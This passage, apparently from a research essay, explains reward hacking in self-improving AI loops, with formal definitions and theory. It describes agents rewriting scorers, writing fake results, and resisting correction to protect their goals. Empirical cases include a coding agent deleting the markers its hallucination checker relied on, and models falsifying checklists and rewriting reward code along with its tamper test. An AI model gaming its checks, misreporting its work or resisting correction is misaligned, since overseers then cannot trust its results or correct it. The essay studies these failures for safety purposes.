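# Reward hacking when a learning loop can edit its own stored rules

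## What the loop is and what it means to game its rules

Reward hacking occurs when an automated system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a software agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, so it drove in circles hitting the same blocks instead of racing.

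Some newer systems improve themselves in rounds. An automated process, called the loop, proposes a change to an AI agent, runs the changed agent, scores it, and keeps or discards the change. The loop saves the changes it keeps in a rule store, meaning the files, memory, database or model parameters that carry rules from one round to the next. The agent in the racing game could only steer its boat, but a loop that can write to its entire rule store can also edit the rules that award points, raising the score without changing the agent's work.

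### One round of the loop

The agent in such a loop is usually a language model inside a harness, the code that runs the model, gives it tools and memory, scores it and records the result. Each round, the loop takes an existing version of the agent, the parent, and proposes a change to it, such as a reworded prompt, a new note or a patch to the harness code. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, the parent works from the logs of its own benchmark runs. The harness then runs the changed version on a set of tasks, and the evaluator, the part of the loop that applies the scoring rules, turns the outputs into a score. A selection step uses the scores to decide which versions survive and which of them become parents. The harness records the scores and versions, and the next round starts from that record.

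*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) divides everything after the proposal into five roles: execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation. The division is useful because an edit to any one role can change which version the loop selects. For example, even if the evaluator grades every task correctly, its grades have no effect if later code replaces them before the selector reads them.

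*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a learning loop of this kind: some signal of success steers the changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. A chatbot that appends every conversation to a memory file doesn't qualify, because no signal of success steers what it stores. In the paper's notation, the update is θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ), where θ is the agent's whole stored state, τ the record of what it did in the round, r the feedback, and f the procedure that turns these into the next state. In some systems, part of f is stored in θ, so the loop can edit its own update procedure.

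### Three kinds of stored rule

Most of what a loop stores is working rules, which tell the agent how to do the task. Lin and colleagues give several examples: Reflexion keeps written critiques of its own past attempts, ExpeL extracts general lessons from records of earlier tasks, and Voyager writes reusable skills as code. A loop needs write access to its working rules in order to improve. This access lets the loop change what the agent does but not what counts as success, although the agent may well stumble on behaviour that the evaluator scores incorrectly.

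Judging rules, such as a reward function, test suite, rubric or metric, determine the score. A loop that can edit them can change the score a given performance receives. Some systems grant a version of this access on purpose. Self-rewarding language models, another of Lin and colleagues' examples, train on pairs of answers that the model itself generated and scored, so the same parameters produce both the answers and the grades. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the loop evolve its own evaluators, but replaces one only when a challenger does better on a fixed set of cases with trusted answers.

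Change rules determine which proposed changes the loop keeps and who may make changes. "Keep a change if the score rises" is a change rule, and so is "a person must approve any edit to the test suite". A loop that can edit these rules could lower the bar for its own proposals or remove the reviewer without altering any score. Real examples are scarcer, and the nearest is probably the system in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which the agent can rewrite the procedure that generates its changes. The evaluation stays fixed, and the agent can modify how parents are chosen only in a preliminary experiment. Edits to change rules are also hard to judge quickly because, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out, the best agent at present may not produce the strongest descendants.

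*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) makes roughly the same main distinction. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, while open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. This distinction is harder to apply in a code base. In Iacob and colleagues' main coding run, 83% of the accepted patches modified code used by both the coding agent and the agent reviewing its work. Permission to edit a working rule can therefore amount to permission to edit a judging rule, if both run on the same functions.

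### An invented example

Suppose a support agent handles 100 tickets and actually solves 50. The scorer counts solved tickets and records 50%. The loop then tries four changes, each separately and from this starting point.

| Change | What it alters | Recorded score | Tickets truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50% | 50 |
| A: a better lookup rule | Working rule | 60% | 60 |
| B: close 20 unsolved tickets, which the scorer counts as solved | Working rule | 70% | 50 |
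| C: count any reply as a solution | Judging rule | 95% | 50 |
| D: write 100% into the results file | Recorded score | 100% | 50 |

A selector that uses only the recorded score ranks D first, then C, B and A, although A is the only change that helped a customer. The selector is following its designers' instruction to pick the highest number. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat for this to happen. Wang and colleagues define their categories by the visible difference between the code before and after an edit, not by intent. Their opening example closely resembles change D. In a mostly harmless patch, two lines overwrite the agent's accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it.

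### What to call it

Change B is specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, and it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which satisfied the designers' judging rule without changing it.

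Changes C and D are reward tampering, a term that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use for an agent's improper influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, as C does, or with its input, the information that the function receives about the world. A support agent that filled in the customers' satisfaction forms would be tampering with the input. Writing directly to the function's output, as D does, counts as tampering with the function. The paper notes that such interference is sometimes called wireheading, and its examples include a 1954 experiment in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat.

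Gaming and tampering are not sharply distinct. Change B also relies on altering a field that the scorer reads, the ticket's status, but it counts as gaming mainly because closing tickets is part of the agent's job.

Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once somebody optimises for it. The law is much older than self-improving software and also applies to institutions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

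In its broadest sense, which is also the most useful one for loops, reward hacking covers any route to a higher score that does not serve the true objective, meaning what the designers actually want. B, C and D all qualify. But usage varies. Krakovna and colleagues count tampering as a form of specification gaming. Skalse and colleagues count it as reward hacking and doubt that it can be precisely separated from other forms, since a reward function could in principle forbid tampering like any other behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses specification gaming for the general failure and reward hacking for the closely related kind that exploits the reward signal or the evaluator. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) ties reward hacking to training and specification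 gaming to deployment. Comparing rates between papers therefore requires first checking what each paper counted.

### The formal definition

Skalse and colleagues put the idea into symbols. A policy π is a complete way of behaving, and a reward function gives each policy an expected total reward, J(π). Let J₁ be the expected reward under the proxy, the thing the designers measure, and J₂ the expected reward under the true reward function. Let Π be the set of policies under consideration. The two reward functions are hackable relative to Π if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

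J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2) but has a lower true value.

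In the support agent example, whether the scorer is hackable depends on which policies one compares. From the starting agent to change B, the proxy rises from 50 to 70 and the true count stays at 50, which does not meet the definition because the true count must fall. From A to B, the definition is met, since the proxy rises from 60 to 70 while the true count drops from 60 to 50. If only the starting agent and A had been available, the same scorer would have been unhackable. Applying the definition to C and D takes one more step, because it assumes two fixed reward functions and C rewrites one of them. The natural fix is to treat whatever number reaches the selector as the proxy. Editing the scorer then counts as another policy, and both C and D meet the definition when compared with A.

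Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy set Π contains every stochastic policy, meaning every way of choosing actions with some probability, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant and so ranks all policies equally. For any finite set of policies, there are unhackable pairs in which neither function is constant. Each file that the loop may edit adds policies to Π, and a scorer that was safe for the smaller set may fail on the larger one.

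The definition is strict because it depends only on whether a bad trade exists anywhere in the set, not on how likely a search is to find it. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider it too restrictive and want a definition that excludes absurd proxies and sets a threshold below which true reward must fall. As restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), their definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the original support agent is the reference, none of changes B, C and D is reward hacking by this test, because each leaves 50 tickets solved, no fewer than before. That seems wrong for a loop. The customers are no worse off than at the start, but the loop has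 discarded change A, and its operators believe that the agent solves nearly every ticket.

### What a kept change does to later rounds

An agent that cheats on a single task produces one false result, and the next task starts with the same agent and the same scorer. In a loop, the winning agent becomes the parent of later agents, so if B wins the first round, every descendant closes tickets early unless a later change removes that behavior. Real improvements still raise the score. Adding the better lookup rule to B would raise it from 70% to 80%, because the scorer still gives credit for tickets that the agent really solves.

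If C wins, that link is gone. The lookup rule would add nothing to the recorded 95%, while a canned acknowledgement sent to all 100 tickets would score 100% and solve none. If D sits in harness code that runs every round, all later versions score 100%, and the scores give no basis for selecting between them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes the general point that a fixed bias in evaluation can repeatedly favour the same bad updates, whereas a changing evaluator can also shift the standard that later candidates have to meet.

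Some evidence suggests that real loops pass such changes on. Wang and colleagues ran an automated auditor, a language model, over the published records of several self-improving systems. Where the records showed which version descended from which, they also traced the best agent's ancestry. In the two systems with long runs, edits the auditor flagged in the first ten rounds were still present after 80 to 100 rounds, and the final best agents carried an average of 5.2 flagged edits in one system and 3.5 in the other. In a system with short runs, the average was 0.3. These flags are one model's findings, not confirmed cases. When tested on edits the researchers had planted, the auditor caught about 75% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless ones. Its categories also include faults such as missing records, which do not necessarily inflate a score.

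Reward hacking can also decline as agents inherit rewrites. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a lineage in which the rate fell from 55% of test cases for the first agent to 39% for a later one and 32% for one later still. An agent designed by people had a rate of 39%. The tests came from a family of tasks that was not used in selection, and the designers had deliberately separated the signal that guides an agent's work from the signal that decides which rewrites are kept. There were only 38 test cases, so the last drop represents about three cases, and the measurements do not identify which rewrites lowered the rate.

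## Why an optimiser changes, or protects, its own criterion

In the support-desk example, the selector kept the version that wrote 100% into the results file because it compared only recorded scores. A more capable optimiser could reach the same result by planning. It could predict that editing its judging rules would raise its later scores, and make the edit for that reason. Theorists worked out when an optimiser would benefit from such a plan long before anyone built self-improving coding agents. The answer depends mostly on whether the optimiser is designed to score the future with the rules it has now or with the rules it will have by then.

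### A reward function within the agent's reach

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues write the reward at time t as

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

Sₜ is the state of the world, and Θₜ is a stored parameter that determines what the reward function rewards. Both the agent's actions and the user's corrections can change Θₜ, which is fixed in the textbook setting. A separate, fixed parameter represents the reward function the user intends, so the same state can have different values for the agent and the user.

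Their example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

Rₜ = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area),

where the weights d and r are each either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, which means d = +1 and r = −1, but the agent starts with the two weights the wrong way round. A user stands on one tile and sets both weights correctly when the agent visits. Two other tiles act as switches, and stepping on one flips the corresponding weight.

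In a simplified grid with one rock and one diamond, the agent does best under the starting weights by pushing in only the rock, which earns 1 per step. After it visits the user, it does best by pushing in only the diamond, which also earns 1 per step. If it steps on the diamond switch instead, both weights are +1, and pushing in both objects earns 2 per step. Under the user's intended weights, that outcome is worth 1 − 1 = 0.

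Suppose the extra walking takes k of the T remaining steps, and the agent earns no reward during those k steps. Flipping the weight earns 2(T − k) and leaving it alone earns T, so flipping earns more whenever T is greater than 2k. A five-step detour, for example, increases total reward if more than ten steps remain. An agent that maximises its total future reward will therefore flip the weight in any reasonably long episode, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent sets both weights to +1 and collects everything.

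Their more cautious general claim is that tampering can be a means to reward if the agent can change Θ and the change raises the reward it later receives. They draw the causal links between actions, states, parameters and rewards as a diagram. If the diagram has no path from an action through Θ to a reward, the agent has no incentive to tamper, but a path shows only that the incentive may exist. For instance, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it.

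### Scoring the future with the present rule

At time k, the standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps t. The remedy is to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. The agent still predicts which states a plan will lead to, but it scores all of them with the reward function it holds when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation.

In the simplified grid, the current weights are d = −1 and r = +1, so a goal area with both objects scores 0 and one with only the rock scores 1. The switch still works, and flipping it would raise the number the agent receives later, but the agent no longer uses that number in its comparison.

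This remedy requires an agent that can predict future states and apply its reward function to those predictions. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that it is easiest to build when the agent knows the reward parameter. An agent that learns only from rewards as they arrive cannot separate its original reward function from a flipped one, because after a flip its rewards come from the flipped function. Modification-considering value learning (MCVL) is a practical version of the remedy for trained agents.

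Scoring with the present rule does not improve a bad rule. The agent in the grid now pushes rocks, and whether it lets anyone correct it depends on how it predicts its own future behaviour. If the weights change halfway through an episode, the agent may spend several steps pushing rocks in, then several more pushing them out to make room for diamonds. The paper calls this time inconsistency, and an agent can either account for it when planning or ignore it.

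An agent that takes future changes to its reward weights into account predicts that visiting the user will lead it to gather diamonds later. Its present weights score a diamond at −1 and a rock at +1, so it avoids the user and the switches and gathers rocks. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable systems would tend to preserve their goals because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the future system still pursues it.

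An agent that ignores time inconsistency makes its plans as if it will carry them out entirely under its present weights, even if the stored weights change. Changing the stored weights therefore doesn't affect a plan's score, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid a change. The shortest way out of its starting corner crosses the user's tile. The user then corrects the weights, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on.

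| Agent | What it does | Reward received per step | Value to the user per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both weights to +1, gathers both objects | 2 | 0 |
| Uses present weights, predicts its changed behaviour | Avoids user and switches, gathers the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Uses present weights, ignores its changed behaviour | Passes the user, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

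Everitt and colleagues derive the behaviours in the table, and the numbers are for the simplified grid with one object of each kind. The agent that protects its weights does the most harm here, but only because it started with the wrong ones. With the right ones, protection would have kept it away from the switches. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice open, since it depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Standard learning algorithms may already favour one or the other. Some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions the agent goes on to take, seem to account for changes in behaviour. Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available actions, seems to ignore them.

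Both results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can read it, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the future reward parameter. For the agent that protects its weights, the parameter must also carry no information about what will happen next, since otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction. Privacy looks doubtful in a code base like that of Iacob and colleagues, where the working agent and its reviewer share functions, so an edit to the judging code could change behaviour directly.

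None of this protects the information that the reward function receives. In a second version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations, and the current reward function counts them as real. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead. An agent that has added a fake diamond to its observations can still represent, in its model, that the goal area is empty. Everitt and colleagues accept this as a solution if the reward function can interpret the model correctly. Otherwise, the agent may find internal states that the function misinterprets.

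### Three ways to value a self-modification

An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), treats the choice more abstractly. With each action, the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will use from the next step on. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to what has happened so far. The agent sums these numbers over time, discounting each further step by another factor of γ, which is below 1. A variant lets the agent choose its whole future policy. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's ability to modify itself, because if an agent that can make any modification at any time leaves its goals alone, a more limited agent should too.

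The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent submits that command depends on how it values the future, and the paper defines three ways it could do so.

| Agent | Scores a future step with | Assumes future actions come from | Attitude to changing its utility function | Main risk |
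|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function in force by then | Either policy | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its policy as modified by then | Avoids it | Resists correction |

Some invented numbers show the difference. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the most that any sequence of events can be worth. Suppose playing properly yields an average of 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. The hedonistic agent compares 10 with 5 and submits the command. The realistic agent predicts that, after the command, it would have no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones. If careless play yields 0.1 per step by the present function, submitting the command is worth about 1 rather than 5, so the agent keeps playing.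 The ignorant agent calculates 5 either way, because it assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now. It may or may not submit the command, and it doesn't foresee the damage if it does.

The paper proves that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Hibbard had proved a weaker result, that an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value will not change its utility function. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, regardless of how the agent breaks ties.

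The 2016 paper's realistic agent is the same as the later paper's protective agent, and its ignorant agent closely matches the later paper's agent that lets the user correct it. The 2016 paper treats the ignorant agent's indifference as a defect because the agent may wreck its own code, while the later paper treats it as useful because the agent does not resist correction. I see no contradiction, because such an agent treats a correction and a corruption alike. Its safety therefore depends heavily on who else can write to the rule store.

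If designers intend a realistic agent's utility function to improve as the agent learns, the agent does better by its current utility function if it stops learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers its utility in the short term. The theorem covers only the utility function, so the chess agent could still rewrite the chessboard program to report wins.

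The theorem also assumes perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it fails for agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, model the environment inaccurately or discount the future incorrectly. In such agents, self-modification can cause performance to deteriorate exponentially and a well-aligned agent to drift gradually out of alignment. For example, if each rewrite lost 1% of the remaining performance, about 37% would be left after a hundred rewrites. Loops built on language models have all four imperfections to some degree, so the theorem describes a design to aim for but does not guarantee how existing systems will behave.

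### A machine that demands a proof

The strictest version of judging by the present criterion is also the oldest of these. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The initial program has two parts. One interacts with the environment using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own initial code and its utility function u. The search produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and the machine runs a rewrite only when it has proved that

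u(run the rewrite now) > u(keep running the present program).

The right-hand side includes all the rewrites the present program might still find, because that program would keep searching. A proof therefore shows that running this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. The left-hand side covers everything the rewritten program would do, including its later changes to itself. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that a harmless rewrite might lead to a destructive one.

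The inequality is a change rule and u is a judging rule. The machine can rewrite both, but it can replace u only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old u. In the chess example, it would need to prove that switching to a u that always returns 1 leads to more success as measured by the old u.

A Gödel machine must ignore even a real improvement if it cannot prove that the change helps. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. Today's loops face a more basic obstacle, because nobody has axioms from which to prove that a reworded prompt will help a language model fix software. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* is named after the Gödel machine but tests its changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they help. This makes the method usable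 but gives up the guarantee, because a benchmark score can rise for reasons that a proof about u would have excluded.

Even with proofs, the machine protects only what u measures. Schmidhuber's standard example of u is the expected sum of future reward inputs. A machine with this u has no reason to replace the formula, but if it could prove that seizing the input channel would bring in more reward, the proof would justify doing so. Schmidhuber describes a related case in which, in some environments, the best strategy is to repeat a single "pleasure center-activating action" forever, and the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

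### Criteria learned from evidence

So far we have assumed that the criterion is in the store from the start. Many systems instead learn it as they go, from ratings, corrections or logs. The agent can then change the criterion by influencing this evidence, without editing anything.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses an envelope to illustrate the danger that an agent could rewrite its own goal. If the agent is told to maximise the reward function that was in the envelope an hour ago, nothing it does can change its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can choose its own goal by writing the contents itself. A third instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still change the contents, but doing so doesn't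 affect its goal.

The paper calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. Each possible environment μ fixes a probability for each reward function R, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history), summed over all μ.

A process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over possible outcomes, and unriggable if that average is the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be manipulated.

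In the running example, a child chooses between two careers, banker and doctor, by asking one parent and adopting the reward function that parent names. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, because banking is assumed to be the easier goal to achieve. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favour, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career, and the process is riggable.

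Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whichever career follows.

| | By the banker function | By the doctor function | What the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9, by the banker function |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1, by the doctor function |

Asking the father is better by both functions, but the child still asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty", meaning that the optimiser accepts a loss by every criterion it might adopt to end up with the easiest one. They prove that an optimal agent never does this if the process is unriggable.

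Even an unriggable process can give an agent an incentive to manipulate its reward. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each function still comes up half the time, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

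The paper also trained agents by Q-learning on a small grid version of the career problem. Money was worth 10 under the banker function, a stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor function, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one setting, both parents would have said doctor. The first agent learned to ask nobody, which left it with an even mixture of the two functions. It went straight for the money, for a nominal value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 and a true value of −0.1. A second agent used the answer that the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her, and it collected the stethoscope for a true value of 0.9. A learning loop behaves like the first agent if it skips an audit that would have tightened its rubric.

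Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent which infers the intended reward function directly from feedback needs a correct account of how the feedback relates to the user's intentions. An agent that instead relies on what would have happened under a fixed, safe policy may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Both designs can also give an agent a reason to seek more information by unwelcome means, such as forcefully questioning the user. Decoupled approval also weakens the agent's influence over its feedback, by having people judge actions chosen separately from the ones the agent takes.

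### Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

These arguments all concern agents that compare plans by expected reward or utility. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that this is usually a poor description of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimiser that is rewarded for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza if it could have only one.

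Turner argues that reward in training mainly reinforces the computations that led to it. An agent that repeatedly receives reward after eating pizza becomes more likely to eat pizza, but it does not necessarily learn to value the reward signal. If the agent never tampers with the signal in training, tampering is never reinforced. A 2023 note limits Turner's essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without using a model of the environment to plan.

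Planning systems are different from trained policies. In the comments on a later post, *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, one reader objects that tree search does maximise reward directly, as does AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Systems in the style of AlphaGo combine such a search with learned heuristics. The reply concedes the point for AIXI in theory. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues take a middle position on trained policies. They acknowledge that the utility of such an agent is "a kind of fiction", since a deployed policy may receive no reward at all, but argue that the fiction can predict the agent's behaviour because the agent acts as if it were optimising its training reward. Whether it does so for a particular model is an empirical question that the theorems cannot settle.

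Turner's argument seems right as a warning against assuming that the language model inside a loop is trying to raise its score, but it applies much less to the loop as a whole. A greedy selector picks the version with the highest recorded score, even when another version solves more tickets. Such a selector fits Turner's definition of a reward optimiser fairly well, even if every model call inside the loop is harmless.

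Which of the three value functions applies to the loop depends on which copy of the judging rules scores a candidate. In the support-desk example, change C counts any reply as a solution. If the harness scores the candidate with its own edited scorer, C gets 95%, and the loop is in the same position as the hedonistic chess agent. If the harness uses the parent's scorer, C gets 50% and gains nothing. Change B, which closes unsolved tickets, gets 70% either way because it exploits a fault that both scorers share. Change D still gets 100% if the candidate can write to the results file after scoring. Using the parent's rules therefore stops C from raising its score, but not B or D.

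A loop that judges every proposal by its current rules can also block repairs to those rules. Suppose an engineer proposes a scorer that checks whether customers' problems went away. Under the old scorer, a version that closes tickets early still scores 70%, while one that solves more of them scores 60%. The loop therefore has no basis for accepting the better scorer, and someone with authority over the rules has to install it.

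### Selection without a plan

Reward hacking can happen in a loop even if no component wants a higher score or represents the scorer. Everitt and colleagues allow for something similar when they discuss how capable an agent must be before tampering becomes relevant. They write that tampering may take advanced causal reasoning, but that "competence often precedes comprehension".

Suppose that 1 proposed edit in 200 accidentally inflates the score, through a bug, a careless default or a misread file, and that the loop tries 1,000 edits. If the edits are independent, the chance that at least one inflates the score is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the expected number is five. The chance passes one half at 139 edits. A greedy selector then keeps an inflating edit whenever its recorded score beats the alternatives, which is often easy because genuine improvements require solving harder and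 harder tasks, while an inflated score can go straight to the maximum.

Reviewing the edits helps less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues' auditor caught about 75% of planted faults. If a filter stopped 75% of the inflating edits, their rate would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 800, but the chance of at least one getting through in 1,000 tries would still be about 71%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the filter would have to catch about 99% of them.

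The rate of 1 in 200 is invented, and real edits are not independent. A loop that keeps modifying the same few files may repeat one mistake many times or never make it. A model that reads its own score logs may also find edits that inflate its score more often as it learns what the scorer rewards. Even so, using a model that isn't optimising for its score gives no protection unless it produces such edits so rarely that the loop is unlikely to hit one in all the edits it tries.

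Selection can protect the criterion in the same way. Suppose that, after change D has written 100% into the record, a patch removes the offending lines and also improves the agent, so that it solves 60 tickets. The patch scores 60%, which is below the parent's 100%, so the selector discards it. The inflated score survives every honest correction that has to pass through the selector. In Omohundro's argument, the system predicts a threat to its criterion, but this loop protects the score without any such prediction.

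## Gaming by editing the scorer or the record of the score

In a side experiment with the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent, Zhang and colleagues used its self-rewriting loop to try to fix a fault in the agent. The highest-scoring version still had the fault, but its code no longer wrote the markers that the scorer needed to detect it.

### Removing the markers

The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a language model that can call tools such as a command line. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests of the Django web framework had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had not run any.

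The researchers detected these hallucinations with special tokens. Whenever the agent actually called a tool, its code wrote the tokens into the log next to the tool's name, input and result. A model that imitated such an entry would copy the tokens into its own text, so the checker searched the model's text for them.

Each version of the agent worked on three tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems from real code repositories. On each task, it earned one point if its log contained no hallucinations, and a second point if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

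The loop ran for 150 rounds. The version at node 114 of the family tree scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second modification deleted the lines that wrote the special tokens, although the agent had instructions not to change them. The checker then had no tokens to find, so it reported no hallucinations, but the underlying problem remained.

New code replaced the deleted lines and stored the same information about each tool call under ordinary labels. A comment described the change as a switch to a structured format. The patch would look like routine tidying to a reviewer who didn't know how the checker worked. It doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check, and the score would have been the same either way.

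The version at node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, which an agent could get by scoring, for example, 2 points on two tasks and 1 on the third. Its ancestors first improved the logging to help the agent detect hallucinations. They then tried several remedies, including one that deleted a tool call from the agent's output if no tool had actually run. Zhang and colleagues say that node 96 reduced the problem to some extent without "objective hacking", their term for optimising the measure instead of the task. Deleting an invented tool call is closer to objective hacking than this suggests, because it also deletes the text that the checker searches. But unlike the change at node 114, it has a real benefit, because the agent no longer passes on the results of tests that never ran.

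In the terms used earlier, node 114 is a case of reward tampering through the scorer's input. The judging rules stayed the same, and the agent could not read them because the researchers hid the checking functions while it modified itself. But the tokens came from the agent's own main file, which it had to be able to edit to improve.

Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when they left the checking functions visible. They give no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. Hiding the functions evidently did not prevent the hack at node 114, and the agent may have inferred from the instruction to leave the tokens alone that they mattered.

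The loop's selection step also favoured the wrong version. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, and it picks parents roughly in proportion to their scores, with a penalty for those that already have many children. Node 114 was therefore more likely than node 96 to become a parent when both had the same number of children.

### Earlier laboratory evidence

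A year earlier, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) had produced a more direct form of tampering in the laboratory. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. Some of the models then edited their own reward function, although training had never rewarded them for doing so.

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the series with OpenAI's models. The first task rewards a model for agreeing with a user's philosophical views, and the second for overrating poor poems that the user wants to submit with a university application. In the third and fourth tasks, the user asks whether every item on a checklist was completed before an expensive training run. Some items assigned to the model are unfinished, and it earns the reward by writing to a file that everything is done.

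Only the last task involves the reward function. The user asks how many training episodes have run so far, and no file contains the answer. The model has access to a mock copy of the code that computes its reward and a test that checks whether anyone has altered that code. The model passes if it rewrites the function to return a positive number, but it avoids detection only if it also changes the test.

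Denison and colleagues had speculated that such behaviour might be "too complex to be discovered via exploration". McKee-Reid and colleagues tested this by letting models try repeatedly without any training. A model attempted a task, saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better and tried again, and it could see all its earlier attempts. The reflections serve as working rules in this small learning loop.

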